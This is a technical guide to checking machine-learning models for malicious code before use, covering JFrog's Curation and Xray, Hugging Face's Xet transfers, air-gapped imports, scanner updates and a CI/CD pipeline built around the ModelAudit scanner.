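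JFrog states that it has "verified intelligence" on 97.1% of Hugging Face models. The remaining 2.9% would be about 95,000 of the 3.27 million public repositories that Düzgün counted in 2026. New uploads are probably over-represented among them, since JFrog needs time to process each one. The 97.1% figure also does not measure accuracy. A model in the catalogue can still be malicious if JFrog's scanners missed the harmful part, and JFrog does not define what an entry must contain to count as verified.

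A company's policies can block models for reasons other than malicious code, such as their licence or age. JFrog describes an age rule that holds back new versions for 14 days, so that other people have time to discover a poisoned release. This is a simple defence for a team that can wait two weeks, but many teams want a new language model on the day it is released.

Curation can also replace a blocked package with the newest version that meets the company's rules. This keeps ordinary software builds from failing, but it would be a poor default for models. Another revision may have different weights and give different answers, which a developer who pins a commit hash is trying to avoid. JFrog explains the feature in terms of software dependencies, so a company should check how it handles models before turning it on.

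### A model that the catalogue does not yet list

When a model is missing from the catalogue, Curation has no data to check it against its policies. For each policy, the company can choose to block the model until the data arrives or to skip that policy and apply the others. JFrog expects an analysis to take up to four hours, and usually two or three.

The choice interacts with another setting. By default, Curation does not go back to models that are already in the cache. It applies current policy to them only if an administrator has turned on "Enforce Policy on Cached Packages". Suppose a publisher uploads a malicious model at 9:00, a developer requests it at 9:30, and JFrog's catalogue lists it as malicious at noon:

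| Missing from the catalogue | Cached models | At 9:30 | After noon |
|---|---|---|---|
| Policy blocks | Either setting | Refused | Refused |
| Policy skipped | Not rechecked | Delivered and cached | Artifactory keeps serving it |
| Policy skipped | Rechecked | Delivered and cached | Blocked, but the developer still has a copy |

A company could end up in the middle row, the bad one, by letting teams skip the wait without changing the cache setting. Blocking delays new models by a few hours and old ones not at all, which seems a good tradeoff for most companies.

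A developer who can't wait may request a waiver, which somebody has to approve. The waiver lasts two days unless the approver picks another period, up to a year, and it ends early if the catalogue gets the data. Because the catalogue has no data on the individual version, the waiver covers the whole package. For a model, that seems to include any revision the publisher adds while the waiver lasts.

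JFrog also has a feature that scans a package when someone first requests it, which might solve this problem, but JFrog does not say whether the feature covers Hugging Face. JFrog's *On-Demand Curation* presents it as a service for sources outside the public catalogue, with Docker, the common format for packaged software, as the main example. Large models could be a problem even if Hugging Face is covered, because JFrog warns that a large Docker image can time out on the first request after its scan, and many models are bigger than most Docker images.

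Curation has supported Hugging Face since Artifactory 7.77.3, according to JFrog's *Supported Technologies*. For some other sources, such as the Python package index, a developer can run a command to test a project against the company's policies in advance. There is no such command for Hugging Face models, so a developer has to try downloading a model to find out whether a policy blocks it.

### Xray and the models already in storage

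Xray is JFrog's scanner for files that Artifactory already holds. For a model, it can identify the format, find the licence and report malicious content, but how much of this it does depends on how the company stores the model. JFrog's *ML Models* gives these capabilities:

| Capability | Hugging Face models | Models found in generic storage |
|---|---|---|
| Identifies the model for an inventory | Yes | Yes |
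| Finds the licence | Yes | No |
| Detects malicious models | Yes | No |

A generic repository accepts any kind of file. If a data scientist downloads a PyTorch model, renames it and uploads it to the team's generic repository, Xray will recognise it as a PyTorch model and add it to the company's inventory, but will not check it for malicious code. Someone who sees the model listed in Xray could easily assume it has been checked. Xray also recognises models inside Docker images, where the same limit probably applies. Artifactory's Machine Learning repositories, which companies use for models they have trained themselves, also accept pickle files, and JFrog's table has no separate column for these repositories.

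It is also not entirely clear how Xray checks a Hugging Face model. *ML Models* describes an analysis of the files stored in Artifactory. JFrog's page on malicious models instead describes scanners that examine public models on Hugging Face and add their findings to a database of known malicious models. If Xray only compares stored models with that database, it will have no result for a model that a company trained or altered itself. The lack of malicious-model detection in generic storage fits this reading, because a file there has no Hugging Face name to look up. To find out, a company could ask JFrog, or upload a harmless test file it made itself and see whether Xray flags it.

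Xray identifies 24 file types, including safetensors and ONNX, a format for moving models between frameworks. JFrog's list of types that it scans for malicious code is shorter. It includes pickle, PyTorch and GGUF. It reasonably omits safetensors, but it also omits `.keras` files. The list may be incomplete, since JFrog's scanner on the hub flagged `.keras` files in the test by Digregorio and colleagues. JFrog also states that source-code scanning does not apply to models, so a company that permits `trust_remote_code` should not count on Xray to inspect the Python files beside the weights.

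Xray could once block downloads from remote repositories as well. JFrog scheduled that feature's removal in phases between April and November 2026 and told customers to use Curation instead. Xray still scans, and its policies can still block downloads from local repositories, according to JFrog's *Detect Shadow AI*. But for models that come through the proxy, a company with Xray and no Curation now gets a warning instead of a block. An administrator who set up the old rule years ago may not have noticed.

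### Scanning a local copy

The third check does examine the file, wherever it came from. `jf malicious-scan` is a command that looks for harmful code in models on a local disk, without loading them. A developer could use it on a model from a colleague's USB stick, or on one that Xray has identified in a generic repository but not scanned:

```bash
jf malicious-scan --working-dirs="./models"
```

Without the last part, the command searches every folder below its starting point. It can print its findings as a table or write them in formats that other programs read, so it can be used as a pipeline step. JFrog's *Scan Your ML Models* lists more model formats than Xray's page does, including `.keras` and several more pickle extensions. Neither list includes Skops, the format whose exploits the hub had labelled "Safe".

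JFrog's documentation still lists the command as a beta feature, and customers need a licence for another product, the AI Catalog, to run it. The results appear only on the user's machine, so a security team can't look in Artifactory to see who ran a scan or what it found. A customer that wanted proof of scans would have to collect the results itself.

### Xet and the missing whole file

Older download methods fetch a model file as one stream. Xet, which Hugging Face now uses to store and transfer large files, splits each file into small chunks. The file's content determines the chunk boundaries, so a change in one part of a file leaves most of the other chunks unchanged. Xet groups the chunks into bundles of up to 64 MB called xorbs.

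Xet saves a lot of traffic by transferring only the chunks of a file that have changed. In JFrog's example, a publisher changes 2% of the weights in a 50 GB model. The older system would store and transfer all 50 GB again, while Xet would transfer roughly 1 GB. Xet is also becoming hard to avoid, since version 1.0 of Hugging Face's Python client adopted it fully for file transfers.

To download a file through Xet, the client asks the hub for it and receives an access token and the address of a second server. That server supplies a list of the file's chunks and where to find them. The client then fetches the parts of the xorbs that it needs and joins the chunks into a file on the developer's machine. When Artifactory proxies the download, it caches the ranges that clients request, rather than complete xorbs, and serves them to later clients.

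This makes caching efficient but scanning difficult. A scanner that receives only a range from the middle of a xorb can't follow a pickle's instructions or find the pickles in a PyTorch archive. The proxy might not even receive every part of a file, because a client that already has most of the chunks from an earlier version could request only the new ones.

JFrog does not document whether Artifactory ever assembles the whole file, or when Xray can scan it. JFrog's article on Xet says that Artifactory scans incoming models and blocks threats before they enter the network, but does not explain how this works when a file arrives in pieces. The article also describes Artifactory as storing files by range in one place and as whole files in another.

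The gap may not matter much for a public model, because Curation needs only the catalogue entry and JFrog's scanners examine public models on the hub, outside the customer's proxy. It matters more to a company that wants to scan the exact files it received, perhaps with another vendor's tool. One fairly simple option is to leave Xet off, since Artifactory uses it only if an administrator enables it. Another is to download the model through the proxy to a separate machine, where the client assembles the complete files, and scan them there before anyone else gets access.

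Xet also has practical drawbacks. It works only with Artifactory's remote repositories, and JFrog advises against enabling it if a virtual repository includes that remote repository, because downloads can fail. JFrog also reports a rare fault in the client that can leave a file incorrectly assembled after a very fast download. But JFrog says Xet can handle files larger than 50 GB, so a company that works with the largest models may still want it.

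### Why the company must block direct access

All of these arrangements depend on people using the proxy, and `HF_ENDPOINT` is only a setting on the developer's machine. If it is missing, Hugging Face's software downloads the model directly from the hub as usual. This can happen by accident, for example when a new laptop lacks the setting or a developer runs the code in a container that does not inherit it. Neither Curation nor Xray will have any record of the model. JFrog's tool for finding unapproved models would not help, since it searches what is stored in Artifactory.

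The company has to block direct access to Hugging Face at the network, because otherwise developers can choose whether to use the proxy. In a scenario from JFrog's *Package and Repositories Use Cases*, an engineer sets up a remote repository and at the same time blocks developers' access to the public source.

Blocking Hugging Face completely means blocking more than one address. In *Download via Xet*, a July 2026 thread on Hugging Face's forum, a user whose firewall allowed only `huggingface.co` found that downloads moved to other domains partway through. The reply listed nine addresses from Hugging Face's documentation, spread over `huggingface.co` and `hf.co`, and warned that they may change. The user wanted to allow this traffic, but a company trying to block it would need the same list. Blocking `huggingface.co` alone would stop ordinary downloads, which begin there, but someone with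 a working link to a storage server might still get a file.

A rule that covers both domains and all their subdomains is safer than nine separate entries. The administrator should test it, because some firewalls apply `*.hf.co` to only one level of subdomains and would therefore block `cdn-lfs-us-1.hf.co` but not `cas-server.xethub.hf.co`. The proxy needs an exception so that it can reach the hub. Every model then arrives through that one server, which makes a security flaw in Artifactory more serious. The rule also does not block copies of the same model on other websites.

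JFrog's *Introducing Package Traffic Controller* argues that plain blocking breaks builds, produces support requests and encourages developers to look for ways around it. JFrog's alternative, which comes with Curation, redirects the traffic. It works with network security services that many companies already use to inspect outgoing connections, such as Zscaler and Cloudflare Gateway. The service decrypts a request for `huggingface.co` and answers with a redirect to Artifactory. The developer's software follows the redirect, Curation checks the model, and the download continues or fails. The developer doesn't have to set `HF_ENDPOINT`, and the method also covers AI agents that download models on the same machine.

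JFrog has an interest in this argument, but the complaint about plain blocking is believable, and redirection deals with the forgotten setting. However, redirection does not support Xet, so each workstation must set `HF_HUB_DISABLE_XET=1` and use ordinary downloads, which may be slower. This probably also gives the proxy whole files to scan. Models that require the user to accept terms work only if the proxy has its own Hugging Face credentials, because the redirect does not pass on the developer's.

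Redirection also leaves part of the direct route open. JFrog's *Configuration by Package Type* tells administrators to redirect GET requests to Hugging Face, which fetch content, but not HEAD requests, which fetch only details about a file. The HEAD requests presumably still go to the hub, so a company could not block `huggingface.co` completely on those workstations. And if the security service's software isn't running on a laptop, nothing redirects the download.

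JFrog's *Limitations and Troubleshooting* warns that build servers often reach the internet by a different path from workstations, in which case the redirect does not apply to them. JFrog advises pointing the build servers' software directly at Artifactory. A firewall rule that blocks direct access from that network is also useful, because a job without this setting will then fail and somebody will have to fix it.

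## Bringing a model into a network with no internet connection

Some organisations keep their most sensitive systems, such as military computers or the controls of a power station, on a disconnected network. A proxy there can't fetch a model from the hub, so somebody has to download it elsewhere and carry it in. The transfer is a natural point at which to check every model, but the lack of a connection also cuts the scanners off from their vendors' updates.

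### One import from start to finish

GitLab, which sells a platform for storing and building code, publishes instructions for running its AI features on a network with no internet connection. The example uses Mistral Small 3.2, which is about 48 GB. An administrator downloads it on a connected machine, moves the folder to the offline network and starts the model. The example doesn't include naming a revision, recording a hash or scanning the model, because it is meant to get the software running. Cloudera's *Downloading and uploading Model Repositories for an air-gapped environment* describes a similar manual transfer. A more careful import of the same model takes several extra steps.

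The administrator looks up the commit hash, downloads exactly that revision and writes a manifest, which lists every file with its SHA-256 hash:

```bash
hf download mistralai/Mistral-Small-3.2-24B-Instruct-2506 \
  --revision "$COMMIT" --local-dir model
rm -rf model/.cache
(cd model && find . -type f -exec sha256sum {} + | sort) > manifest.txt
```

The `rm` line deletes records that the download program leaves in the folder. The manifest shows what arrived, which could differ from what the publisher uploaded. The hub displays a SHA-256 hash for each large file, which the administrator can compare with the manifest.

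The first scan happens on the connected machine, where every tool has current data. The scanner should examine the downloaded folder rather than look up the model by name. According to Palo Alto Networks' *Scanning Models*, the company's scanner fetches the latest version from Hugging Face unless the user supplies a commit hash, so a scan by name could pass files that differ from those on the disk. Somebody also has to read any Python files. HiddenLayer, which sells security tools for AI, lists `.py` in its *Model Scanner Release Notes* (2025) among the file types that its scanner recognises but does not scan.

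The model then waits in quarantine on a machine used for nothing else. A two-week wait would match the age rule JFrog describes for new releases. Afterward, the administrator updates the scanners and scans the model again.

The transfer methods GitLab lists are physical media, a bastion host (a hardened machine that people must go through to reach the network) and a cross-domain solution (a system that passes only approved data between networks). Some organisations use a one-way link, whose hardware can carry data in but not out. The receiving side can't request a damaged file again over such a link, so it needs its own way to detect damage.

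Inside, the administrator builds the manifest again and compares the two copies:

```bash
(cd model && find . -type f -exec sha256sum {} + | sort) > inside.txt
diff manifest.txt inside.txt
```

If the files are identical, `diff` prints nothing. The more common command, `sha256sum --check`, detects altered or missing files but not extra ones, and an attacker might add a pickle or Python file. Someone who tampers with the disk could also rewrite a manifest stored on it. To guard against this, the administrator can sign the manifest or send its 64-character hash by another route, such as a printed sheet.

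If the hashes match, repeating the scan inside the network with the same scanner and rules adds little, because it will normally give the same result for the same bytes. Using a different vendor's scanner for the second scan is more useful, because scanners often disagree.

Finally, the administrator uploads the model to the internal repository under its commit hash. Artifactory appears to accept whatever revision the uploader types, so a second person should check that revision against the import record.

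The administrator also has to bring in the program that runs the model, and a model scan doesn't cover that program. In GitLab's example, it is vLLM, a server for language models, whose container image is about 9 GiB compressed. Both copying tools in the instructions drop image signatures, so the administrator has to verify any signature before the transfer.

### What each check needs from outside

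On a disconnected network, a catalogue lookup can use only the last copy of the vendor's list that somebody carried in, so it returns no results for models released after that copy was made.

One way around this is to run the lookup outside the isolated network. *JFrog Curation for Closed Environments*, an article by the reseller ALMtoolbox, describes a controlled outer zone where Curation checks components before anyone promotes the approved ones to the isolated network. The article covers software packages, but the same arrangement should work for models, since the lookup happens where the catalogue is current.

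A rule-based scanner such as Fickling needs only its program and its rules. Unlike a catalogue, it can examine a model that nobody outside the organisation has seen. Its existing rules still detect the attacks they were written for, and they become outdated only when the scanner's makers learn of new attacks.

A cloud scanning service needs an internet connection and may not work at all on a network without one. The same applies to some products advertised as "local", which read the file on the customer's machine but depend on the vendor's servers for the rules or the result.

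### Updating an isolated installation

Xray normally fetches new data from JFrog every hour. For isolated networks, JFrog provides an offline mode, in which an administrator downloads an update package, moves it to the Xray server and applies it from the administration page. JFrog's *Xray Offline Database Sync* gives the download command, which takes the customer's licence number and the name of a data stream:

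```bash
xr offline-update --license-id="$LICENSE" \
  --stream=public_data --target=./xray-update
```

The other two streams are `exposures` and `contextual_analysis`. Afterwards the administrator should check the time of the last update on Xray's "DB Sync" page, because if an update fails unnoticed, the old data stays in place. JFrog tells customers to do this "frequently" but suggests no interval. *How to Automate JFrog Xray Offline Vulnerability DB Sync Using REST APIs* (Rao and Sun, 2024) describes a way to automate the steps, though a person may still have to carry the package across.

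It isn't clear whether this update helps Xray detect malicious models. JFrog lists the database's contents as known vulnerabilities, its own security research, and licence data, and does not mention verdicts on malicious models. An isolated Xray could therefore be up to date on software flaws but have no data on last month's malicious models. A customer should ask JFrog for a written answer on whether the update covers them before relying on it.

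JFrog's command-line tools download scanning components from a JFrog website when they run. JFrog's *Working in Air-Gapped Environments* tells administrators to copy these components into an internal repository and point the tools there. The instructions don't mention `jf malicious-scan` by name.

HiddenLayer's scanner is easier to keep isolated. The company's *Hybrid and Disconnected Modes* describes two ways to run the scanner on a customer's own machines. In hybrid mode, the model stays on those machines but the results go to HiddenLayer's website. In disconnected mode, nothing leaves the machines, including the results.

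According to HiddenLayer's *Airgap Installation*, an administrator installs the isolated version by downloading a bundle containing the management software and a container image of the scanner, then carrying both into the isolated network and installing them. The scanner's report gives each file's SHA-256 hash, which the administrator can compare with the manifest to confirm that the scanner checked the right file.

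The guide covers installation but not updates. New detection rules come with scanner releases, so updating presumably means carrying in a new image. The image is labeled `airgapped`, with no version number, so two downloads a month apart would have the same label. The scan report includes the scanner's version, which is better to record than the label.

HiddenLayer published a release about once a month between February and September 2025, so an organisation that brought in the latest image every week would usually get the rules it already had. Sonatype prepares new data daily for its isolated product, but that data covers vulnerabilities in open-source components, and Sonatype says isolated installations may get updates more slowly.

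### What Palo Alto's local scan sends out

Palo Alto Networks bought Protect AI in 2025 and now sells model scanning under its Prisma AIRS brand. Its 2025 datasheet, *Prisma AIRS AI Model Security*, says that scans run "entirely on-premises" and that models never leave the customer's environment. Both statements can be true of the model files even if other information leaves the environment.

The scan runs through a small program that the customer installs. Palo Alto Networks' *Install AI Model Security* instructs the user to log in to the company's cloud to get this program, then give it credentials and a cloud address to use whenever it runs. The company's *Prisma AIRS AI Model Security API Reference* requires every request to go to that address, including those that submit scans and fetch results. The customer's rules for blocking models are also stored in the cloud. On a disconnected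 network the program could not reach that address, so the scan would almost certainly fail.

Palo Alto Networks doesn't appear to publish an exact list of what a local scan transmits, but the records its service keeps are a good indication. According to the company, these records have fields for the model's name and location, each file's path and format, the user who started the scan, and the outcome. When a file breaks a rule, the record can also include the file's hash and the suspicious import. The web console shows the model's complete file structure, according to the company's *Viewing Scan Results*. Its *Privacy Datasheet Prisma AIRS* (2025) lists administrators' user names and some email addresses among the data the company processes in the United States.

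This is a minor disclosure for a company protecting its own weights, but a defence contractor might object because a folder name can reveal what a project is about. The contractor could still use the service on the connected machine, since doing so would reveal only that somebody had downloaded a public model.

### How long a malicious model stays in use

Suppose an organisation updates its database and imports a model on day 0. On day 10 the vendor lists the model as malicious. If the organisation updates every 30 days, the verdict arrives on day 30, by which time the model has been in use for a month, including 20 days after the vendor knew about it. Other intervals give these results:

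| Database refreshed every | Verdict arrives | Total days in use | Days in use after the vendor's verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| Day | Day 10 | 10 | 0 |
| 7 days | Day 14 | 14 | 4 |
| 30 days | Day 30 | 30 | 20 |
| 90 days | Day 90 | 90 | 80 |

The table assumes that updates reach the isolated network instantly and that the scanner rechecks stored models after each one. Without those rechecks, the model stays in use indefinitely, even if the scanner's database is up to date.

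The result also depends on when in the download cycle the vendor publishes the verdict. If somebody downloads the database every *R* days and takes *L* days to carry it across and install it, the delay after a verdict is between *L* and *R* + *L* days, and *L* + *R*/2 on average. With a 30-day cycle and a three-day transfer, the average is 18 days and the maximum is 33, which occurs when the vendor publishes the verdict just after a download. A weekly cycle reduces these figures to 6.5 and 10 days.

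More frequent updates would not have helped during the first ten days, when no database listed the model. Quarantining the model on the connected side for two weeks and then scanning it again would have caught it before it crossed. The same quarantine inside the network would not have caught it, because on day 14 the internal scanner would still have its data from day 0.

The organisation can also keep a copy of each imported model and its manifest on the connected machine, check them every day against current data, and send a short warning into the secure network if a verdict changes. This could reduce the delay after a verdict to a day or so without moving the database. It requires disk space and someone to read the alerts, which seems a small burden compared with daily transfers into the network.

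### Loading the model without a network

Hugging Face's software tries to contact the hub by default. According to Hugging Face's *Hub Python Library documentation*, setting `HF_HUB_OFFLINE=1` stops it from making web requests to the hub, so it uses only cached files and reports an error if one is missing. This saves time on a disconnected machine because the software doesn't have to wait for a request to fail. The setting is also useful on a connected machine, where it prevents the library from replacing a checked model with a newer one without notice.

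The setting suits machines that read models from their own disks. A machine that fetches models from an internal repository through `HF_ENDPOINT` has to make web requests, so an administrator would probably have to leave the setting off there and rely on the network to block all other requests.

Many failures come from copying the files in the wrong arrangement. The library's cache has its own folder structure, and the instructions for Open WebUI, a web interface for language models, are to preserve that structure when copying a cache to an offline machine. A plain folder, like the one in the import above, also works if the program gives the folder's path instead of the model's name. In *HuggingFace offline error*, a thread on Hugging Face's forum, a user had set the cache location but the library still could not find the model's configuration. One suggestion was to turn on `trust_remote_code`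 and download from a mirror site, but this requires a network connection and would bypass the import checks.

Models that fetch code as they load are harder to bring across, because a model's `config.json` can point to Python code in a different repository. With `trust_remote_code=True`, the library downloads that code without the user noticing on a connected machine, but on a disconnected one loading fails with an error because only the first repository was copied. HiddenLayer added a check for such pointers in March 2025 under the name "repository sideloading", since the code comes from outside the scanned repository.

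The administrator can fix this by importing the other repository too, at its own fixed revision and with its own review. To find such gaps before the transfer, the administrator can load the model on an isolated test machine with `HF_HUB_OFFLINE=1`. Loading the model runs whatever code it contains, so this test should follow the scan and use a machine that the administrator can wipe.

`HF_HUB_OFFLINE` affects only Hugging Face's own software, so it won't stop a model's Python file from downloading something with another library. On a disconnected network the download fails anyway, and the security team can see from a log of the blocked connection that the model's code requested something nobody had brought into the network.

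### What national agencies ask for

Australia's cyber security agency, the Australian Signals Directorate (2025), published the main official guidance on imported models in October 2025 and revised it in March 2026 with agencies from Canada, Japan, New Zealand, Singapore, South Korea, the United Kingdom and the United States. The guidance covers AI supply chains in general rather than disconnected networks in particular, and it lets each organisation choose its priorities.

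Much of the guidance matches the import described above. It recommends validating models "at the point of retrieval", preferring formats that can't run code, and checking hashes or signatures. It also recommends keeping a registry of the exact versions tested and approved, and repeating the tests for each new version. Organisations should prefer reputable publishers but still treat everything from the web as untrusted. The guidance notes that a hash can't reveal changes made before the publisher released the file.

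The Australian Signals Directorate's summary of the revision, *Artificial intelligence and machine learning* (2026), lists quarantine among the additions, but only for data. It advises organisations to hold outside data on a dedicated isolated system and scan it before moving it to internal systems. The guidance doesn't recommend the same for models, which is odd because a model saved as a pickle file is at least as able to run harmful code as a training set.

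The revision added performance testing for models, both at the start and at intervals afterwards. This could reveal some poisoned weights that a file scanner would miss. The Australian Signals Directorate also suggests pruning or fine-tuning a model to disrupt malware hidden in its weights, though this often reduces its performance. Either step changes the files' hashes, so an organisation should compare the manifests beforehand and write a new manifest afterwards.

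The guidance recommends model scanners but warns that their effectiveness "can be hard to verify". It advises users to assess the tools for themselves before relying on them, but does not explain how.

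## A model scan as a step in a build and deployment pipeline

On a connected network, a CI/CD pipeline can do most of this import automatically. It can fetch an exact revision, record the hashes, scan the files and stop if something is wrong. But a pipeline that includes a scanner can still deploy an unchecked model if the scan never started or the pipeline ignored its result.

### Promptfoo's sample workflow

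ModelAudit is a free scanner that reads model files without loading them. It comes from Promptfoo, which makes tools for testing AI applications. Promptfoo's *ModelAudit* lists 44 scanners for different formats, including Skops, which neither of the hub's commercial scanners supported. Promptfoo also publishes sample configurations for several pipeline systems. The one for GitHub Actions, GitHub's own system, is a useful starting point.

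The workflow runs when somebody opens or updates a pull request, a proposed code change that colleagues review. According to Promptfoo's *CI/CD Integration*, the workflow lists the files that the change adds, copies or modifies and keeps those with one of 13 extensions, such as `.pkl`, `.pt` and `.gguf`. If none remain, it skips the scan. Otherwise it scans each file and saves a report. A final step fails the job if any report shows a critical problem, but not if there are only warnings.

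A pipeline step normally passes or fails based on its exit code, a number that every program returns when it finishes. Zero means success, and any other number stops the job. ModelAudit returns 0 if it finds nothing, 1 if it has warnings or critical findings, and 2 if the scan itself failed. According to Promptfoo's *Model Scanning*, code 2 also covers inconclusive scans and scans that found no files.

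The sample discards this information by adding `|| true` to the scan command, which turns every exit code into 0 so that one bad file doesn't interrupt the loop. The final step relies on the saved reports instead. If the scanner crashes on every file before writing a report, the final step has nothing to read and fails. If it crashes on only one of several files, the job can pass. The sample also names each report after the model file without its folder, so the report for `new/model.pkl` can overwrite the one for `old/model.pkl`.

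The weekly scan in the same guide is also supposed to open a ticket when it finds something critical, but it doesn't. A finding makes the scan command return 1, so GitHub skips the step that would trigger the ticket. The job shows as failed, but somebody has to check its status to notice.

Promptfoo's *Advanced Usage* has a better version for GitLab. It stops if the exit code is above 1. Otherwise, it reads the report and stops if any issue is marked "critical".

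### Models that never appear in the code repository

The sample workflow checks only model files that somebody has committed alongside the code, and large models are rarely kept there. Suppose a developer adds this line to a service:

```python
model = AutoModelForCausalLM.from_pretrained("example-org/summariser")
```

The pull request changes a `.py` file, which isn't among the 13 extensions, so the workflow skips the scan and GitHub shows a green tick. If the build runs this line to pack the model into an image, the build server downloads the model later. Otherwise the service downloads it when it starts, while no pipeline is running. The line doesn't specify a revision, so a later restart could download different files.

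The trigger also has smaller gaps. Its list of extensions leaves out `.skops`, `.joblib` and `.ckpt`, as well as the Python and configuration files that can bring in code. The trigger skips renamed files too. Teams that do keep large models beside their code often use Git LFS, which stores the file elsewhere and leaves a short text pointer in its place. GitHub's checkout step doesn't fetch the real file by default, so the scanner may check only the pointer. Scanning the whole model folder, with LFS turned on in the checkout step, would close most of these gaps.

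None of that helps with a model downloaded during the build or at startup. The remedy is to treat the model as a declared dependency. The team lists it in a small file, here called `model.json`, and a change to that file starts the scan:

```json
{
  "model": "example-org/summariser",
  "commit": "<40-character commit hash>"
}
```

The company then blocks its build servers and production machines from reaching the hub or the general proxy, so they can fetch models only from a repository of approved ones. If a developer forgets to list a model, the download fails. Searching the code for `from_pretrained` is a useful extra check, but it can miss models because the model's name may come from a setting and other libraries use different functions.

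### The pipeline in full

The workflow below keeps Promptfoo's scanner but changes almost everything else. It assumes the Artifactory proxy described earlier and a build server with the tools installed at fixed versions and enough disk space for the model.

```yaml
name: model-intake
on:
  push:
    branches: [main]
    paths: [model.json]
permissions:
  contents: read
  security-events: write         # needed to upload the scan report
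defaults:
  run:
    shell: bash                  # also stops if part of a pipe fails
jobs:
  intake:
    runs-on: [self-hosted, model-intake]
    environment: model-intake    # secrets available to main only
    steps:
      - uses: actions/checkout@v4
      - name: Fetch
        shell: python
        env:
          HF_ENDPOINT: https://company.jfrog.io/artifactory/api/huggingfaceml/hf-remote
          HF_TOKEN: ${{ secrets.PROXY_READ }}
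          HF_HUB_DISABLE_XET: "1"
        run: |
          import json, re
          from huggingface_hub import snapshot_download
          m = json.load(open("model.json"))
          if not re.fullmatch("[0-9a-f]{40}", m["commit"]):
              raise SystemExit("Give a full commit hash, not a branch")
          snapshot_download(m["model"], revision=m["commit"], local_dir="model")
```

The workflow starts after a colleague has approved the change to `model.json`, not when the pull request opens. A pull request can also change the workflow, so if the secrets were available when it opened, someone could remove the scan and upload a model anyway. The drawback is that developers don't see the scan result until after the merge, but the model can't be deployed before then.

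JFrog's command-line tool offers an alternative, `jf hf download`, which can record each file's SHA-256 hash with the build. According to JFrog, it downloads `main` unless the user gives a revision. It also gets the hashes by querying Artifactory, so they describe the server's copy. The next step here hashes the files that actually arrived:

```yaml
      - name: Record
        run: |
          rm -rf model/.cache
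          (cd model && find . -type f -exec sha256sum {} + | LC_ALL=C sort) > manifest.txt
          echo "HASH=$(sha256sum manifest.txt | cut -c1-64)" >> "$GITHUB_ENV"
      - name: Scan
        run: |
          modelaudit scan model --strict --no-cache --timeout 1800 \
            --format sarif --output scan.sarif
      - name: Report
        if: always()             # upload even when the scan fails
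        uses: github/codeql-action/upload-sarif@v3
        with:
          category: model-intake
          sarif_file: scan.sarif
```

The manifest lists every file with its hash, as in the manual import. Hashing the manifest gives one 64-character string, the content hash, which changes if anyone alters, adds, removes or renames a file. `LC_ALL=C` makes every machine sort the list in the same order.

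Any exit code other than 0 stops the job before the model loads. The `--strict` option makes ModelAudit examine all file types and tightens its licence checks, so a model can fail for reasons unrelated to malware. `--no-cache` prevents the scanner from reusing an old result.

The next step loads the model for the first time:

```yaml
      - name: Load
        run: |
          docker run --rm --network none --read-only --tmpfs /tmp \
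            --cap-drop ALL --user 65534 -e HOME=/tmp -e HF_HUB_OFFLINE=1 \
            -v "$PWD/model:/model:ro" -v "$PWD/load_test.py:/load_test.py:ro" \
            model-test:2026-12 timeout -s KILL 900 python /load_test.py
```

The container has no network access and receives none of the job's secrets. It can read the model but can't change it, and the test ends within 15 minutes. The script `load_test.py` loads the tokenizer and the model from `/model` and generates a few words. It doesn't set `trust_remote_code`, so a model that needs its own Python code will fail the test, and someone will have to review that code.

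This step mainly shows that the model works without downloading anything else. It is a weak test for malware because, unlike a dynamic scan, it doesn't record what the process tried to do. A container also shares its host's operating-system kernel, so a company that expects hostile files should use a virtual machine and delete it afterwards.

If the model loads, the last step stores it:

```yaml
      - name: Store
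        env:
          HF_ENDPOINT: https://company.jfrog.io/artifactory/api/huggingfaceml/hf-approved
          HF_TOKEN: ${{ secrets.APPROVED_WRITE }}
        run: |
          jf hf upload model "$(jq -r .model model.json)" --revision "$HASH"
          echo "Approved: $HASH" >> "$GITHUB_STEP_SUMMARY"
```

`hf-approved` is a local Hugging Face repository, with the content hash used in place of the revision. Only the pipeline's account can upload to it, and that account doesn't have permission to overwrite files, so nobody can replace an approved model under the same hash. A generic repository could also store the files, but Xray doesn't scan generic repositories for malicious models.

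An engineer then copies the hash into the service's deployment settings, which is another change that a colleague reviews. The deployment fetches that hash from `hf-approved` into an empty folder and checks it again:

```bash
python -c 'import sys; from huggingface_hub import snapshot_download as get
get("example-org/summariser", revision=sys.argv[1], local_dir="/srv/model")' "$HASH"
rm -rf /srv/model/.cache
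actual=$(cd /srv/model && find . -type f -exec sha256sum {} + \
  | LC_ALL=C sort | sha256sum | cut -c1-64)
[ "$actual" = "$HASH" ] || exit 1
export HF_HUB_OFFLINE=1          # the service loads /srv/model only
```

The download fails if someone enters a hash that the pipeline never approved, and the comparison fails if the files have changed since approval. A matching hash shows only that these are the approved files. Model signatures are used to verify who published them.

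The scan should finish before any test opens the model file. Palo Alto Networks' *How to Integrate Prisma AIRS Model Scanning in CI CD Pipeline* recommends running the scan in the test stage, alongside the unit and functional tests. In GitLab, however, jobs in the same stage normally run in parallel, so a test that loads the model could run code hidden in it before the scan finishes.

### Severity thresholds and SARIF

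The pipeline above saves its findings in SARIF, the Static Analysis Results Interchange Format. This is a standard JSON layout for reports from programs that check code, and GitHub can display it on a repository's security page, though private repositories need a paid licence. A shortened finding looks like this:

```json
{
  "level": "error",
  "ruleId": "MA-PICKLE-ISSUE",
  "locations": [{"physicalLocation":
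    {"artifactLocation": {"uri": "model/weights.pkl"}}}],
  "message": {"text": "The file imports os.system"}
}
```

`ruleId` identifies the rule and `level` gives the severity. ModelAudit converts its "critical" findings to `error`, warnings to `warning` and informational findings to `note`. Other systems can read the same file. DefectDojo's *HiddenLayer*, for example, describes how to import HiddenLayer's SARIF reports into DefectDojo, a program for tracking security findings. The import also works on networks that can't connect to HiddenLayer's service.

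Uploading a report doesn't block anything. One of Promptfoo's samples also omits `if: always()` from the upload step, so GitHub skips the upload whenever the scan step fails, including when the scanner finds something.

A team that finds the strict setting too noisy could block only critical findings by replacing the scan command with this:

```bash
code=0
modelaudit scan model --no-cache --timeout 1800 \
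  --format sarif --output scan.sarif || code=$?
[ "$code" -le 1 ] || exit "$code"
jq -e '[.runs[].results[]? | select(.level == "error")] | length == 0' scan.sarif
```

The third command stops the job if the scan itself failed. The last one counts the `error` findings and fails if there are any, or if the report is missing.

A rule that blocks only critical findings could admit a file that the scanner never examined, because Promptfoo shows "Unknown or unhandled format" and "File too large to scan" as warnings. A team that chooses this setting should test it with a harmless file in an invented format.

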